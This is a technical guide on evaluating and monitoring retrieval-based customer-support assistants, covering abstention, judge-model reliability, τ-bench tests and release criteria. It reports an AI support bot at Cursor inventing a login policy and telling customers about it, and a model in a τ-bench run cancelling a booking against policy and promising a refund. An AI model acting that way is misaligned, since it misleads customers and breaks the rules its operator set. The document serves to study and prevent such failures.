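Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, asked three small models the same questions with different passages. In one version, none of the five passages contained the answer. In another, one passage supported a wrong answer, because software had replaced the correct name, date or number with a similar one. For example, one altered passage gave Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn as the singer of a song. The software could make such a passage for 532 questions.

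When told to abstain if the text did not contain enough information, the models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when the text was misleading. Of the answers to misleading texts, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. The instruction makes a model check whether the text contains an answer, so it can fail when the text contains a wrong one.

Setiawan also tested stricter methods. The last column of the table shows how many questions the model refused to answer under each method, out of those it had answered correctly from good text with the plain instruction. The figure for the plain instruction is zero by definition.

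| Method | Answered despite misleading text | Correct answers lost with good text |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 0% |
| Instruction to reason first about whether the text is sufficient | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from the model's answer without documents | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's answer without documents | 14.0% | 31.0% |

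The last two methods compare the text with what the model learned in training, so they would work poorly for a company's own rules. A shop's refund period, for example, is usually not in the training data. If the model learned 30 days because many shops offer that, the check may reject the shop's page even though its 14-day period is correct.

Like Setiawan's altered passages, an outdated policy is fluent, relevant and apparently complete. Setiawan's study did not test outdated documents, but *Stale-Document Poisoning* did, and found that instructing the model to follow the document over its prior knowledge roughly doubled the damage. Telling the model to rely only on the documents prevents it from inventing rules, but also from using correct knowledge when a document is out of date.

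The assistant has to follow the company's documents on prices, refund periods and other company rules. For general questions, such as how to turn on Bluetooth on an old phone, the model's training may cover more than the help page, so the assistant can answer from that training and label the answer as general advice. If a document about medicine, law or software conflicts with what the model learned in training, the assistant can report the conflict to the document's owner, who can find out which is right.

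### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer saves the company $4, a wrong one costs $40, and abstaining costs nothing. If p is the chance that the answer is correct, answering gains on average

4 · p − 40 · (1 − p) = 44 · p − 40

This is positive only if p is above 40/44, or about 0.91, so the assistant should abstain even when it has a 90% chance of being right.

The threshold depends on what an error costs. If a wrong delivery date costs only $4, an answer is worthwhile above 0.5. If a wrong answer about insurance cover costs $4,000, the threshold is 0.999, and hardly any assistant can show that it is this reliable. Abstaining is rarely free either, because the customer has to wait for a worker or gives up. In general, with a benefit B, a cost of errors C and a cost of abstaining A, the assistant should answer if

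p > (C − A) / (B + C)

If abstaining costs $2 in the first example, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 38/44, or 0.86.

The calculation requires the actual probability that an answer is correct, which may be far from the model's stated confidence. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. Suppose only 80 of 100 such answers are correct. The company gains $320 from those and loses $800 on the other 20, an average loss of $4.80 per answer, even though the stated confidence for every answer was above the threshold.

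To calibrate the figure, the company has people who know the rules grade a sample of answers, then replaces each level of stated confidence with the share of answers at that level that were correct. A sample of 100 can be too small. If 95 of 100 answers are correct, the true share could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, which isn't enough to show that it exceeds 91%. With 475 of 500 correct, the range narrows to 93% to 97%. The company needs separate samples for different kinds of questions, and new ones when it changes the model or its rules.

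Calibration cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives both the same confidence. In the tests by Rayeed and colleagues, the larger models gave their wrong guesses an average probability of 0.77 to 0.99 when the page named only the disease family. Suppose such answers are right half the time, whatever confidence the model states. Calibration then lowers the confidence of every answer to 0.5, and the assistant abstains every time. This prevents the errors, but the company still needs better documents or a lookup to answer those questions.

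Too much caution also costs money. If the last method in Setiawan's table worked equally well on a company's data, it would prevent about 28 answers for every 100 questions with misleading text, nearly all of them wrong, and save about $1,100. For every 100 questions that the assistant would have answered correctly, it would lose 31 answers, worth $124 in total. The method is therefore worthwhile only with at least one question with misleading text for every nine that the assistant would answer correctly, and a company with a well-kept knowledge base would lose money on it.

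An error rate does not capture all the harm from unanswered questions, such as the many about size and fit at Flipkart. People who often get no answer may stop asking, even when the assistant could answer. When the assistant cannot answer fully, its reply is more useful if it gives the part of the answer that the documents support, says what is missing and offers to transfer the user to a person.

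### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's programming tool, found that switching between devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" calling the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, which quoted it from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

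Sam was an AI support bot, and the policy did not exist. The bot told several customers about it, according to a New York Times report quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. The story spread among programmers, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, apologized on Reddit for the "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

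Anysphere has not said which documents the bot could search or what its instructions were, so the exact cause is unknown. However, the case fits the pattern of a question that the company's data could not answer. If the company was still investigating the bug, there was probably no help article about it. Many subscriptions limit the number of devices, so such a rule was a plausible explanation for the logouts. The invented policy did more harm than a vague reply would have, because it told paying customers that the product no longer did something they relied on.

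An assistant that abstained could have replied that it found no explanation for the logouts and passed the report to an engineer. That would also have been more useful to Anysphere, since reports of the same unexplained problem from several customers are a sign of a fault.

### Turning unanswered questions into documents to write

Each abstention shows the company something that its customers want to know and its assistant could not find. To use this information, the company stores the question, the passages that the search returned and the part that remained unanswered. Software can group questions with similar embeddings, so that "I opened the box" and "the seal is broken" count as the same problem. Somebody then has to find out why each group had no answer, because a new document is often the wrong remedy. A shop's list for one month might look like this:

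| Question | Times asked | Why there was no answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | 110 | The assistant cannot see orders | Connect it to the order system |
| Can I return opened headphones? | 90 | The shop has no rule | The returns manager decides on one and writes it down |
| Do you deliver to Iceland? | 60 | The search missed the delivery page | Improve the search or the page's wording |
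| How do I clean the ear pads? | 40 | Support workers know, but nobody has written it down | A worker writes a short article |

Only the questions about opened headphones and ear pads need new text. A language model can draft the article on ear pads from workers' past replies, but it cannot decide whether the shop takes back opened headphones.

The number of questions on a topic is a reasonable first guide to which article to write next, but the harm a wrong or missing answer could do matters too. Three questions about whether a battery is safe after a fall should come before 40 about ear pads. A sudden rise in questions needs attention the same day. If 20 customers ask within an hour why they cannot log in, an engineer should look for a fault before anybody writes an article.

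A list of abstentions leaves out questions that the assistant should have declined but answered, as Cursor's bot did. A company can find some of these by running a sufficiency check like the one by Joren and colleagues on a sample of answered questions. If the text was insufficient to answer a question, the company adds that question to the list, even if the customer seemed satisfied.

Once the new article is in the search index, the company asks the assistant the original questions again, along with some it already answered well. At IBM, the search worked less well as the documentation grew, so an article that fills one gap can push the right passage for another question out of the results.

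## Testing an assistant before release

Before release, a company needs to know how often its assistant gives wrong answers, how much harm they could do and which part of the system causes them. The company finds this out by asking the assistant questions that experts have already answered and comparing its replies with theirs.

### Writing the questions and reference answers

The best starting point is a random sample of real questions from recent chats, emails and support tickets, with personal details removed. Questions that a language model writes from the company's documents take less work to collect but are too easy. *WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds using the help articles of the website builder Wix. In one set, a model wrote one question per article. A second set had 200 questions that customers sent to support, and a third had 200 that a model condensed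 from customers' chats with a support bot. A judge model rated how much of the information in the reference answer the search found, on a scale from 0 to 1. Keyword search scored 0.95 on the questions written from articles, 0.73 on customers' own questions and 0.55 on those from chats. A question written from an article tends to share its wording and needs only that article, whereas 27% of customers' own questions needed more than one.

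Subject experts then write a reference answer for each question. At Wix, they listed every article the answer needed and included exactly what the customer had to know. Three colleagues reviewed each draft, which needed a majority vote to pass, and two senior experts checked the whole set. For questions from chats, people followed each answer to see whether the steps solved the problem.

Wix told its experts to rely only on the articles, not on their own experience. This makes the reference answers consistent, but if an article is outdated, the answer based on it is too, and an assistant that repeats the error scores well. To measure correctness, a company should ask the owner of each rule to confirm the reference answers that depend on it. It should also store a copy of the documents with the test so it can later tell whether a score changed because of the assistant or the documents.

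A random sample contains few of the questions that are most likely to go wrong. Wix's team even removed chat questions that the articles could not answer, so *WixQA* says little about abstention. The company therefore has to add such questions on purpose. An online shop might use these:

| Type | Question | What the assistant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recently changed | "I ordered headphones on January 5 and got them 20 days ago. Can I have a refund?" | Refuse the refund under the new 14-day rule and mention possible store credit |
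| Unanswerable | "I opened the box. Can I still return them?" | Say that it found no rule and offer a hand-off to a support worker |
| Ambiguous | "Can I still cancel it?", from a customer with two open orders | Ask which order |
| Forbidden to the asker | "What address is order 4417 going to?", from another customer's account | Reveal nothing about the order |

For an internal assistant, testers should ask each question about restricted information from two accounts, one with access and one without, to check that the assistant refuses unauthorized users but still answers authorized ones.

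Pairs of similar questions with different answers are also useful tests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of returning a damaged item and returning an item after a change of mind. An assistant that matches the word "return" to a single policy will get one of the two wrong.

Testing follow-up questions requires whole conversations, which take longer to prepare. *RAGAPHENE: A RAG Annotation Platform with Human ENhancements and Edits* (Fadnis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators at IBM create them. They write a question without looking at the documents, get a reply from a live RAG system, replace any irrelevant passages, correct the reply and label the question as answerable or not. Because they correct each reply before continuing, the next question builds on true information. A second person accepts, edits or rejects the finished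 conversation. Most of the 31 annotators surveyed needed more than 30 minutes for one good conversation. At that rate, 200 conversations would take over 100 hours, not counting review.

The company should split the questions into two sets before anyone starts improving the assistant. Developers use one set to find and fix errors, and keep the other, the held-out set, for the final test. If they used every question for both purposes, they could adjust the prompts and documents until the assistant answered them all correctly, and the score would no longer predict how it handles new questions. Different wordings of the same question belong in the same set.

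### Locating the fault in a failed answer

A single score shows that an answer is wrong but not why. Graders should record four results for each question: whether the search found the needed passages (recall@k), whether the retrieved text supports the answer, whether the answer is correct, and whether the assistant was right to answer or abstain.

Suppose the assistant tells the customer who ordered on January 5 that she can have a refund because the shop accepts returns for 30 days. The search failed because it found last year's policy but not the current one. The assistant was right to answer, since the current policy covers the question, but the answer is incorrect. It is still grounded, because the old policy gives 30 days. The model followed the text it received, so a better model would probably not have helped. The developers should find out why the old policy is still in the search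 index and why the search missed the current one.

Other wrong answers to the same question point to different faults:

| Needed passage found | Answer grounded | Likely fault | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The search returned an outdated or unsuitable page | Correct the index or the search |
| No | No | The search found nothing useful and the model invented a rule | Improve the search and the instruction to abstain |
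| Yes | No | The model misread or overstated the passage | Change the prompt or the model |
| Yes | Yes | The prompt also contained an old version, or the reference answer is wrong | Remove the old version and check the reference answer |

### How RAGAS scores grounding

RAGAS, a widely used set of automatic measures for RAG systems, calculates grounding claim by claim and calls the result faithfulness. A judge model first breaks the answer into simple statements. It then checks each one against the retrieved passages, and the score is

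faithfulness = statements that the passages support / all statements in the answer

Suppose the retrieved passage is the shop's current returns policy. The assistant replies that the customer can return unused headphones within 14 days, will get a full refund, will get store credit if she is late, and can send them back for free. The passage supports the first two statements. It says only that the shop "may offer store credit" and does not mention postage, so the faithfulness score is 2/4, or 50%.

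Like other grounding scores, this one cannot detect an outdated source. If the retrieved text is last year's policy, an answer that repeats its 30-day period scores 100%, even if the period has since changed.

RAGAS can also penalize an assistant for abstaining correctly. Mohammadi, whose test graded the parts of an answer separately, applied the faithfulness score to 20 replies that he had also labelled by hand. RAGAS gave every reply less than the full score, including the five he considered free of unsupported claims. It counted advice, simple arithmetic and statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ragR* that another RAGAS measure, answer relevance, gives zero to a reply saying that the context does not contain the answer. A company that tries to raise these scores may end up with an assistant that guesses more. Abstentions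 need their own score and should not count towards the grounding average.

Rehman and colleagues also checked how well the judge, GPT-4o mini, recognized unsupported statements. Two people and the judge labelled 383 statements from answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy report and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The judge's labels matched the people's on 90% to 93% of statements, but nearly all the statements were supported, so a judge that labelled every statement as supported would have done about as well.

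Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two raters who each approve 96% of statements at random will agree on about 92% of them (0.96² + 0.04²). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the three texts, the two people had kappas of 0.60 to 0.75 with each other, while the judge's average kappas with them were 0.26, −0.01 and 0.30. The judge rarely flagged the same unsupported statements as the people. A newer model would probably do better, but a company should still check how many known errors its judge catches rather than rely on overall agreement.

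### When a different judge gives a different winner

Mohammadi compared his judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, with his own labels in three rounds of 30 answer parts each. He labelled the parts without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| Round | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First grading rules | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| New category for answers with an added unsupported claim | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| Clearer rules | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
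| Clearer rules, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

The judge usually identified correctly whether the assistant had answered, but had difficulty detecting slight overstatements of the source, which people also find hard. Of the 12 disagreements in the second round, Mohammadi attributed five to his own mistakes and three to the judge's, and considered four borderline. A company that changes its grading rules has to check the judge again, because good results under the old rules are little evidence that it will grade well under the new ones.

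The comparison between models also depended on the judge. When the models had no instruction to stay within the documents, the Haiku judge graded Claude Haiku 4.5 as handling 54% of the parts properly and Llama 3.1 8B as handling 44%, with a 95% interval for the difference of 1 to 19 percentage points. When Sonnet graded the same answers, the figures were 30% and 32%, and the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. Haiku may have favoured its own answers or been too lenient in general. A company choosing between two models should use a third model as the judge and have people grade at least the questions on which the two models' results differ.

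### Dell's judge for support cases

General measures can miss problems that matter in technical support. A reply telling a customer to restart her device may be grounded and relevant, but it does not help if she has already done so. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (Chhabra, Medrano and Verma, 2026) describes a judge developed at Dell that also reads the case description and the earlier conversation. The judge gives each reply eight ratings from 0 to 1 and combines them into a weighted average.

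| What the judge rates | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the retrieved text supports the claims | 0.20 |
| Whether the search found the necessary facts | 0.15 |
| Whether the reply is clear and useful | 0.15 |
| Whether the retrieved text covers everything needed | 0.10 |
| Whether the reply is of the right kind (diagnosis, instructions or a question) | 0.10 |
| Whether commands, codes and file paths are intact | 0.10 |
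| Whether the assistant identified the right problem | 0.10 |
| Whether the steps fit the case and will probably solve it | 0.10 |

The test compared two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, using 469 replies from real support cases. On longer questions, results on general measures were mixed, with Llama scoring higher on faithfulness (0.81 against 0.60) and gpt-oss on relevance (0.83 against 0.73). On Dell's measures, gpt-oss scored 0.81 and Llama 0.71, mainly because gpt-oss was better at identifying the problem and proposing suitable steps.

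On short questions, which averaged three or four words, gpt-oss scored 0.74 and Llama 0.72 when GPT-4 was the judge, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Llama was the judge, gpt-oss scored 0.66 and Llama 0.61, and the difference was highly significant. Here too, the strength of the conclusion depended on the judge, although Llama did not favour its own answers.

Chhabra and colleagues had two experts check 60 of the replies. The judge agreed with them 88% of the time on unsupported claims, 91% on whether commands and codes were intact, and 84% on whether steps were suitable. These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, so they may overstate the judge's reliability, as raw percentages did for RAGAS. Running the judge on all 469 replies costs an estimated $6.60.

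A reply can get a high weighted average despite a serious error. For example, a reply with a command that erases the wrong disk still scores 0.90 if everything else gets full marks. When deciding whether to release an assistant, a company should treat such an error as a failure regardless of the average.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge model flags 6% of an assistant's answers as wrong. To find the true error rate, the company needs to know the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of right answers it passes. The company can measure both by having people grade a sample of answers. Say sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.97.

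If θ is the true error rate, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, the flagged share p consists of wrong answers that the judge caught and right answers that it flagged by mistake:

p = s · θ + (1 − t) · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for judge models:

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1) = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77 ≈ 3.9%

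Of 1,000 answers, about 39 are wrong, and the judge flags 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 961 correct answers, so almost half of the 60 flagged answers are correct.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and t. If the company measured specificity on 200 right answers and the judge flagged six of them, the estimate is 97%, but the true value could plausibly be from about 93.6% to 98.6%. The corrected error rate could then be anything from zero to 5.9%, even if the other figures are exact. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which had very few labels for one catalogue, three of four corrected rates came out below zero. The same paper found that its judge was wrong on 2.3% of items in a film catalogue but 21.8% in Amazon's, so a company should measure a judge separately for each kind of question. The people who check the judge should not see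 its verdicts first, since this could influence them.

A judge that misses many errors can make a poor assistant look excellent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a live system for customer transactions that detected only about a fifth of the error patterns. When such a judge flags almost nothing, the company learns little about the true error rate.

Having people grade every answer is often simpler for a release test, since 500 answers take about 17 hours at two minutes each. An automated judge is more useful for the many smaller tests during development.

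### How many questions are enough

An error rate from a test is an estimate, and a different sample of questions would have given a slightly different result. If an assistant gets 15 of 500 questions wrong, the measured rate is 3%. A common formula for the range of plausible true rates is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.03 and n = 500, it runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%. A company that can accept an error rate of 3% but not 4% cannot decide on this evidence.

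An assistant that makes no errors in a test may still make them after release. If its true error rate is θ, the chance of getting 300 questions right in a row is (1 − θ)^300. This is 5% when θ is about 1%, so a perfect score on 300 questions is still consistent with one wrong answer in 100. After n questions without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. To show at this confidence level that fewer than one in 1,000 answers is wrong, a company needs about 3,000 questions without an error.

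These limits apply to each topic separately. If only 25 of the 500 questions are about refund exceptions and the assistant gets them all right, its error rate on that topic could still be as high as 11%.

Extra questions on difficult topics make the results for those topics more precise, but they distort the overall rate. The company can correct this by weighting each topic by its share of real questions. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 1% of delivery questions, 4% of refund questions and 10% of battery questions, and these make up 70%, 25% and 5% of real questions. The overall rate is

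0.70 · 1% + 0.25 · 4% + 0.05 · 10% = 2.2%

A test with equally many questions on each topic would have given 5%.

Even an accurate error rate can lead a company to choose the wrong assistant, because some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose assistant A makes 15 errors in 500 answers, all wrong delivery dates that cost $4 each, or $60 in total. Assistant B makes only five errors in 500 answers. Three are wrong delivery dates, but the other two wrongly tell customers that their insurance covers an operation and cost $4,000 each, which brings the total to $8,012. Graders should therefore record how serious each error is, and the company should set a separate limit for serious ones.

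### Testing assistants that change orders and accounts

An assistant that can issue refunds or cancel bookings may write a perfect reply and still do the wrong thing. The best-known tests for this are τ-bench and its successors. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, created 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task works like this:

1. A language model plays a customer, following hidden instructions about who the customer is and what she wants.
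2. The assistant gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings.
3. The two talk until the customer is finished.
4. Software compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the assistant gave the customer any required information, such as the amount of a refund.

In one airline task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the assistant has to refuse and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. The conversation can take many routes, but only one final state of the database is correct, so the test can check the database quickly and without a judge model. But this check can miss some errors. If an assistant starts the right return without asking the customer to confirm, it passes even though it broke the policy.

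Customers need an assistant that works every time, not just on a good day. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If an assistant succeeds in 90% of independent attempts, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. In practice, testers run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. They then average the result over all tasks. For a task with six successes in eight attempts, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%.

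In the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but it succeeded in all eight attempts at a task only about 25% of the time (its pass^8). If every task had been equally hard, that figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so the model must have been reliable on some tasks and very unreliable on others. A company can let the assistant handle the kinds of request it handles reliably and leave the rest to support workers.

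### Current results on the τ-bench tests

Models have improved a lot since 2024. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, which covers an updated version of the airline tasks, ranked GPT-5.1 first with 80.0% on November 20, 2026. The page lists a model several times if different providers run it, and 39 entries scored between 75% and 80%. The differences between these scores are often no larger than the variation between runs.

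Some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the test. In one task, the assistant must report savings of "23553" dollars, and a reply of "$23,552.50" fails. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Some tasks are also too easy to pass. When the right response is to refuse a cancellation, software checks only that the database has not changed, so an assistant that ignores the customer would pass.

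OpenRouter also shows why it matters to run each task more than once. In one run, GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, cancelled a booking against policy and promised a $208 refund. In another run of the same task, it correctly refused.

The banking tasks are harder because the assistant has to find the rules itself. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks and a knowledge base of 698 documents for an invented bank. A task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. For example, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the assistant to freeze her card, but given her recent transactions, the bank's rules for that card require the assistant to cancel it.

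The best model in the original paper, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks in a single attempt, and no model completed more than 13.4% of tasks in all four attempts. When the researchers put the right documents directly into the prompt, the best result, by Claude Opus 4.5, was only 39.7%, so the models had trouble applying the rules as well as finding the documents. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a newer leaderboard for these tasks, has Qwen3.8 Max in first place with 51.3%. That is about twice the earlier best, but the model still fails almost half of the tasks. The tasks are deliberately complicated, so a shop that only needs simple refunds can expect much better results.

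Simulated customers are another source of error. According to OpenRouter, the model that plays the customer sometimes ends a conversation too early or reveals its hidden instructions, and using a different model for this role changes the scores. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real people. A company should therefore also have employees play customers, including impatient ones who leave out their order number or change their minds.

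A company can build similar tasks with a test copy of its order system. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) recommends checking that the customer's request is natural, that the simulated customer knows every fact the assistant may need to ask for, and that records in different systems agree before the test starts. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) adds checks that the original τ-bench lacks, including whether the assistant followed the steps in the right order, avoided forbidden actions and verified a customer's identity before revealing information. A refund test might require the assistant to confirm the item with the customer, then refund it once and change nothing else.

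### Testing again after every change

A change that improves one kind of answer can make another worse. Commey tested this with two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, on three sets of 30 tasks. One set required the models to answer from supplied sources with citations, and another required them to extract data in a strict format. Commey then added general-purpose rules to the prompts, as a developer might to improve an assistant.

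| Tasks passed | Original prompt | With general rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers with citations | 26 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Llama, answers with citations | 19 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Qwen, data extraction | 4 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Llama, data extraction | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The new prompt greatly improved Qwen's data extraction but made its answers with citations much worse, which a developer who tested only extraction would have missed. The 95% intervals for Qwen's two citation results, 70% to 95% and 17% to 48%, are far apart, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The prompt's effect on Llama was quite different.

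Commey ran each task in the experiment only once, and the citation test checked for citation marks and expected words, not whether the sources supported the answers. Larger models may also be less sensitive to such rules. But one such example is enough to show that a company can't assume a sensible-looking change is harmless.

The company should therefore rerun its tests whenever it changes the prompt, model, search, passage length or grading rules. Adding documents can also affect existing answers, as IBM found. Commey suggests a set of 50 to 200 questions, which is small enough to run after every change. The set should include past failures, so that the company notices if an error it fixed returns.

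When two versions of an assistant are compared, the questions that only one of them answers correctly are more informative than the total scores. Suppose that, on a test of 500 questions, a new version corrects 12 of the old version's wrong answers but gets four wrong that the old version got right. If the change had made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. Either way, the company should read the four new wrong answers, and it should not release the new version if one of them tells a customer to charge a damaged battery.

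Results can also vary when the company has changed nothing. Mohammadi set a model to its least random mode and ran one case ten times. The model gave the same verdicts in nine of those runs, but in three more runs six days later, it gave the opposite answer each time. The company should run important questions several times and repeat the whole test on a schedule, because a provider may update a model without notice.

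### A sample release standard

Suppose a shop wants its assistant to answer questions about deliveries and refunds directly, and to issue refunds itself. It could set the following requirements before the final test, with people grading the replies:

| What the shop tests | Held-out test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 500 real questions with known answers | All needed passages among the top five results for at least 475 |
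| Correctness | The same 500 questions | At most 7 wrong answers |
| Grounding | The same 500 questions | At most 10 answers with an unsupported claim |
| Unnecessary abstention | The same 500 questions | At most 50 |
| Missing information | 200 questions that the documents do not fully answer | No invented rule in at least 190 replies |
| Recently changed rules | 50 questions | All correct |
| Serious harm | 300 questions on topics such as battery safety | No dangerous advice |
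| Private information | 300 requests from people without access | Nothing revealed |
| Refunds | 50 tasks, 8 attempts each | All 8 attempts succeed in at least 45 tasks, and none of the 400 attempts makes a forbidden refund |

Seven errors in 500 answers give a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 2.9%, so the shop can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 3%. With the earlier figures of $2 for a support worker's time and half of the errors caught, direct answering is cheaper even at an error rate of 2.9% if an average error costs less than about $138. A company whose errors cost more needs a stricter limit and a larger test. The limit on abstentions prevents the assistant from passing by declining every difficult question.

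An assistant that gets the perfect scores required for safety and privacy could still fail up to about 1% of the time. If even one failure in 1,000 would be unacceptable, the shop should not rely on the test alone. It can send all questions about damaged batteries to a person and block access to other customers' orders in the order system itself.

If the assistant fails, the developers will want to study its errors, so the shop will need new held-out questions for the next attempt. The shop may still be able to release part of the assistant's service. For example, an assistant that fails only the refund requirement can start answering questions while support workers continue to issue refunds.

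## Monitoring live conversations and handing them to people

An assistant that passes its release test can still get worse once customers use it. Before Christmas, shoppers may start asking about gift receipts, which the test hardly covered. The company also changes its documents, and the provider replaces old model versions with new ones. At the bank Nubank, an assistant built on GPT-4.1 looked up customers' data before replying, although nobody had told it to. With GPT-5, the assistant skipped this step until the team added an instruction (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*).

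Test scores also do not always predict how well an assistant will do with customers. At Nubank, the versions of one assistant that failed fewer tests generally got better customer ratings. But *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the company T-Tech that favoured the version that did worse with customers. The assistant answers questions about a referral programme. One version followed support workers' standard answers more closely and won 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. With real customers, it handled 78.6% of chats without a person, while the other version handled 84.4%.

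A company can limit the damage from a faulty version by releasing each new version to a few customers first. Nubank starts with 1–5% of customers and watches customer satisfaction, errors and hand-offs (transfers from the assistant to a person).

### Containment is not resolution

Companies commonly use four measures to judge a live assistant.

| Measure | Meaning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
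| Containment | Share of chats in which no person took part | Customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer |
| Resolution | Share of chats in which the customer's problem was solved | Little, but chat records alone rarely show it |
| Repeat contact | Share of customers who return with the same problem within a set time | Customers who gave up or went elsewhere |
| Satisfaction | Average rating from customers who leave one | Everyone who leaves no rating, and errors that customers do not notice |

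Suppose an assistant has 1,000 chats in a week and passes 300 of them to support workers, so containment is 70%. Of the 700 customers who dealt only with the assistant, 120 gave up and 80 came back with the same problem. The assistant resolved at most 500 problems, or 50%, and fewer if some of the other 500 customers believed a wrong answer. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* that a customer who closes the chat without asking for a person counts as a success for containment. To find out how many of these customers gave up, the company has to read a sample of the chats or ask the customers.

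T-Tech's results show how far the measures can diverge. In a randomized test with about 35,000 chats, the new assistant raised containment from 63.3%, the old scripted bot's figure, to 80.8%. However, 39.8% of customers contacted the company again within five days, only slightly fewer than the 42.7% with the old bot. If both figures for the new assistant cover the same chats, the share that ended without either a support worker or another contact is at least

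80.8% + 60.2% − 100% = 41.0%

and at most 60.2%. The lower figure applies if everyone who came back had dealt only with the assistant. Some people may have returned with a new problem, so these limits are only a rough guide to resolution. The time allowed for repeat contact also matters. Within 24 hours, only 21.9% of customers had returned, about half the five-day figure.

Customer satisfaction ratings at T-Tech did not reflect the new assistant's improvement in accuracy. Expert reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of its chats, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. Yet the average ratings, 4.38 for the new assistant and 4.45 for the old bot, did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Customers rated only about one chat in eleven.

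Improving one measure can also worsen another. Gupta and colleagues note that passing difficult cases and frustrated customers to people raises satisfaction but lowers the share of problems the assistant handles itself. A company should therefore look at the measures together and include the chats it handed to people.

### Errors that customers do not notice

Suppose the customer who ordered headphones on December 28 asks for her refund, which the old 30-day policy still allows. The assistant applies the new 14-day policy and politely refuses. She believes it, thanks it and closes the chat. No employee joins the chat, she doesn't contact the company again, and she may leave a good rating. The chat then counts as a success on containment, repeat contact and satisfaction, although she didn't get the refund she was owed.

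Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can't reveal errors that customers don't notice. In an experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot had given a wrong one. People also rarely use the buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of an assistant for software developers rated about 200 of its 36,000 replies, or 0.6%.

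People may prefer a wrong answer to no answer, even when they suspect it is wrong. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 general-knowledge questions with correct answers, invented answers and, for most participants, refusals. People rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones but were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals. Giving a short reason for refusing raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when two of the 18 replies were refusals, but had no clear effect when four were.

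The participants had no problem of their own to solve. A customer who loses money because of an invented answer would probably judge it more harshly than they did. But many customers rate a chat before they discover the error, so their ratings may still favour a guess over an honest refusal.

### A monitoring procedure

The company needs people who know the rules to check answers, including ones that nobody complained about. It can organize this as follows:

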